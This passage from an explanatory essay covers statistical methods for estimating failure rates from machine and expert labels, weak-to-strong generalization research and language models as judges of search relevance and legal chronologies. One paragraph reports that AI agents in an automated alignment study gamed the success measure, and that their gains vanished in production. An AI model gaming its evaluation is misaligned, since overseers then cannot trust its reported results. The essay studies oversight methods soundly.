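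Pinterest applies the same idea to individual items. An item is more likely to be sampled the more often users saw it and the higher its risk score, and a small minimum weight ensures that even low-scoring items can be chosen. The calculation divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection. Inaccurate risk scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. The system has run daily for over a year, but outsiders can't check the actual rates because Pinterest keeps them confidential.

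Weighting corrects for how the team chose the sample, but not for wrong labels. Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples, and Dobi and colleagues show how damaging a few false alarms can be. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, about half of the flagged items will be mistakes. In the collection with 100 failures, the same error rate would add about 1,000 false ones. If the team knows the model's recall and false-alarm rate, it can correct for them:

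true share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Measuring such a low false-alarm rate takes a large human sample of its own, however.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a more general way to combine the two kinds of label. The machine labels everything, and an expert labels a random sample. The average gap between their labels in the sample corrects the machine's overall figure:

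estimate = average machine label − average of (machine label − expert label) in the sample

Labels count as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Survey statisticians already knew this calculation as the difference estimator. Its 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (machine − expert) / n + variance of machine labels / N)

Here n is the number of expert labels and N is the number of outputs with only a machine label. When N is very large, almost all the uncertainty comes from the first term, which is small if the machine and the expert rarely disagree.

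Suppose a machine flags 5.6% of a million outputs as faulty, and an expert labels a random sample of 1,000. The machine flagged 50 of these. The expert rejects 20 of those flags but finds 10 faulty outputs that the machine missed, for a total of 40. The machine therefore flagged 5% of the sample, while the expert found 4% faulty. Subtracting this one-point difference from 5.6% gives an estimate of 4.6% for all million outputs.

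| Method | Estimated share of faulty outputs | 95% margin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expert's 1,000 labels alone | 4.0% | ±1.2 points |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 4.6% | ±1.1 points |
| Tuned version | 4.4% | ±0.9 points |

The expert's figure is probably a little low, because the sample contained a smaller share of flagged outputs than the whole collection (5.0% against 5.6%). The tuned version weights the machine's labels according to how strongly they correlate with the expert's. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the result stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the machine is biased.

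The machine saves fewer expert labels than one might expect from its accuracy. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a proportion of about R², the square of the correlation between the machine's labels and the human ones. In the example, machine and expert agree on 97% of outputs, but R² is only 0.43, so the team still needs about 57% as many expert labels as it would without the machine.

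*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge model is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction of this kind can cut the human labels needed by more than half. In the paper's experiments, the savings were usually smaller.

The basic method assumes that the expert's sample comes from the same collection as the other outputs, and that the expert is right. If the expert simply accepted the machine's labels, the measured gap would be zero, and the formula would return the machine's 5.6% with a tiny margin of error, even if that figure was wrong. The expert in the opioid study changed some labels after reading the AI's reasons, so experts should label the sample before seeing any machine output.

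Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve the problem of rare failures either. If a random sample contains no failures and no false alarms, the machine and the expert agree on all of it. The estimated correction and its estimated uncertainty are then both zero, even if the machine missed failures outside the sample.

### How software can outperform the people who trained it

Software sometimes agrees with an expert more than the reviewers who trained it do, as S-CAL seemed to when Cormack and Grossman later ran it on the opioid documents. This can happen because random mistakes tend to cancel out when the software learns one rule from many labels. Suppose 25 emails are nearly identical and reviewers have an independent 20% chance of mislabelling each one. They will make about five mistakes, but the chance that they mislabel most of the emails is only about 0.04%, so software that gives all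 25 the majority label will almost always be right.

If the reviewers share a misunderstanding, the software will learn it. If they all think, for example, that emails about price lists fall outside the request, all 25 labels will be wrong in the same way, and more labels from the same reviewers will not correct or reveal the mistake.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this difference directly in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained simple classifiers on science questions, using two sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of error. When the errors were random, the trained classifier was much more accurate than its labels. When the errors followed a pattern the classifier could easily learn, it was hardly more accurate than its labels. When the labels contained both kinds of error, training removed most of the random errors but kept the patterned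 ones.

### Weak supervisors and stronger models

The main experiments by Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, asked whether people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. The small model labelled examples, and a much larger model trained on those labels. The researchers also trained the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do, and measured how much of the gap the weak labels had closed:

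gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. When GPT-4 was also rewarded for confidence in its own predictions, it recovered nearly 80%. But on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task developers use to train chatbots, the stronger models usually recovered only about 10%.

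S-CAL learns about the case only from a few thousand labels. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal from earlier training, so the weak labels mostly had to show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues warn that this may have made their tests too easy, because the earlier training included text by people who could do the tasks well. They also expect future models to be better at imitating human errors.

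Later research mostly examines when the gain appears. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested 12 pairs of models and found that students gained more when they and their supervisors made different mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found that using a poor supervisor or training the student too long on the supervisor's labels limits the gain. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites evidence from language models that training on too many of the supervisor's labels can eventually remove the gain.

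Several of the 2026 results are mathematical and apply to simplified models. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) identifies conditions under which the student's error shrinks with the square of the supervisor's, so halving the supervisor's error cuts the student's to about a quarter. It also identifies conditions under which there is no improvement. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a student can filter out its supervisor's noise but inherits its structural blind spots, much as in the experiment with science questions. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) finds that the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one for a particular student.

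The largest experimental gain came from AI agents that did the research themselves. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent a week tuning existing methods on small open models and recovered 23% of the gap. Claude agents then raised this to 97% in five days for about $18,000. Anthropic reports that the agents gamed the measure in ways its researchers had not anticipated. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production.

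All these experiments used tasks with known answers, which let the researchers calculate the gap recovered and notice some of the gaming. They could do neither on work that nobody can judge reliably. Discovery is easier in this respect, because an expert who can't read a million documents can still judge 3,000 of them.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, which weakens the case for using one model to check another. If two models each miss 10% of failures, together they will miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same failures.

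### Language models as relevance assessors

Researchers who evaluate search engines face the same question when they consider replacing the human assessors who label documents at TREC with language models. This would save a lot of money, and the model might not need to be very accurate. Voorhees found that search systems rank in nearly the same order whichever assessor's labels are used, so a model's labels might produce a similar ranking.

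Some recent results support the idea. In the 2026 opioid study, the AI tool's stricter setting agreed with the expert more closely than the human reviewers did. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling with a language model at Pinterest was about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper, with decisions of comparable quality. Pinterest checks the model against the majority vote of three human labels before relying on a new measure.

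The main objection is that a model's errors may favour some systems over others. Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Many search systems now use language models, so a similar bias could affect their rankings.

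Dorner and colleagues show that scoring systems against a judge's labels can reverse their correct order. Suppose a judge gives the right yes-or-no label on 80 of 100 documents. System A is right on the same 80 and five more, and System B is right on the same 80 and 15 more. Scored against the judge's labels, A gets 95 and B gets 85, because a system loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. The researchers produced a similar reversal by using GPT-4 to mark artificially improved versions of Claude's exam answers. With real models, the order was scrambled but not fully reversed.

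Human labels have a similar ceiling, since the best search systems in *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) already scored about as well as a second human assessor. Replacing a human assessor with a model would not raise the ceiling, and it could add a bias towards similar models.

The evidence on both sides is mostly indirect. Goel et al. and Dorner et al. tested answers to questions, Pinterest's labels concern rule violations, and the opioid study had one expert and one definition of responsiveness. A cautious evaluator could use a model for most labels and correct the scores with a random human sample. If the search systems are as accurate as the model whose labels are used to score them, the limit found by Dorner et al. suggests that this would save at most half of the human labelling.

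### Summaries and chronologies

All these methods need labels that someone can mark right or wrong, but lawyers also use generative AI to write case summaries and chronologies. Cameron points out that the Redgrave study tested neither, although the same software licence covers both and lawyers rely on them daily in live cases. He argues that nobody has a clear way to test them, because a chronology has no answer key. Two good lawyers could write different but acceptable chronologies from the same documents.

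A team could still test part of the work by taking a random sample of sentences from a chronology and having an expert decide whether the cited document supports each one. This would give a figure similar to precision. Cameron reports Grossman as saying that a citation to the right document doesn't prove that the AI understood it, so the expert would have to read the documents and not just confirm that the citations exist.

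Measuring omissions is harder. An expert could list the important events before seeing the AI's chronology, and the team could count how many of them the chronology includes. But another expert might choose different events, and unlike documents, events don't form a fixed set that the team can sample.

A chronology can also mislead even when every sentence is accurate. Suppose it says that an engineer reported a fault on March 3 and that the company shipped the product on March 10, but leaves out an email of March 5 confirming the repair. An expert who checked both sentences against their sources would find no error, and could discover the omission only by finding the email.
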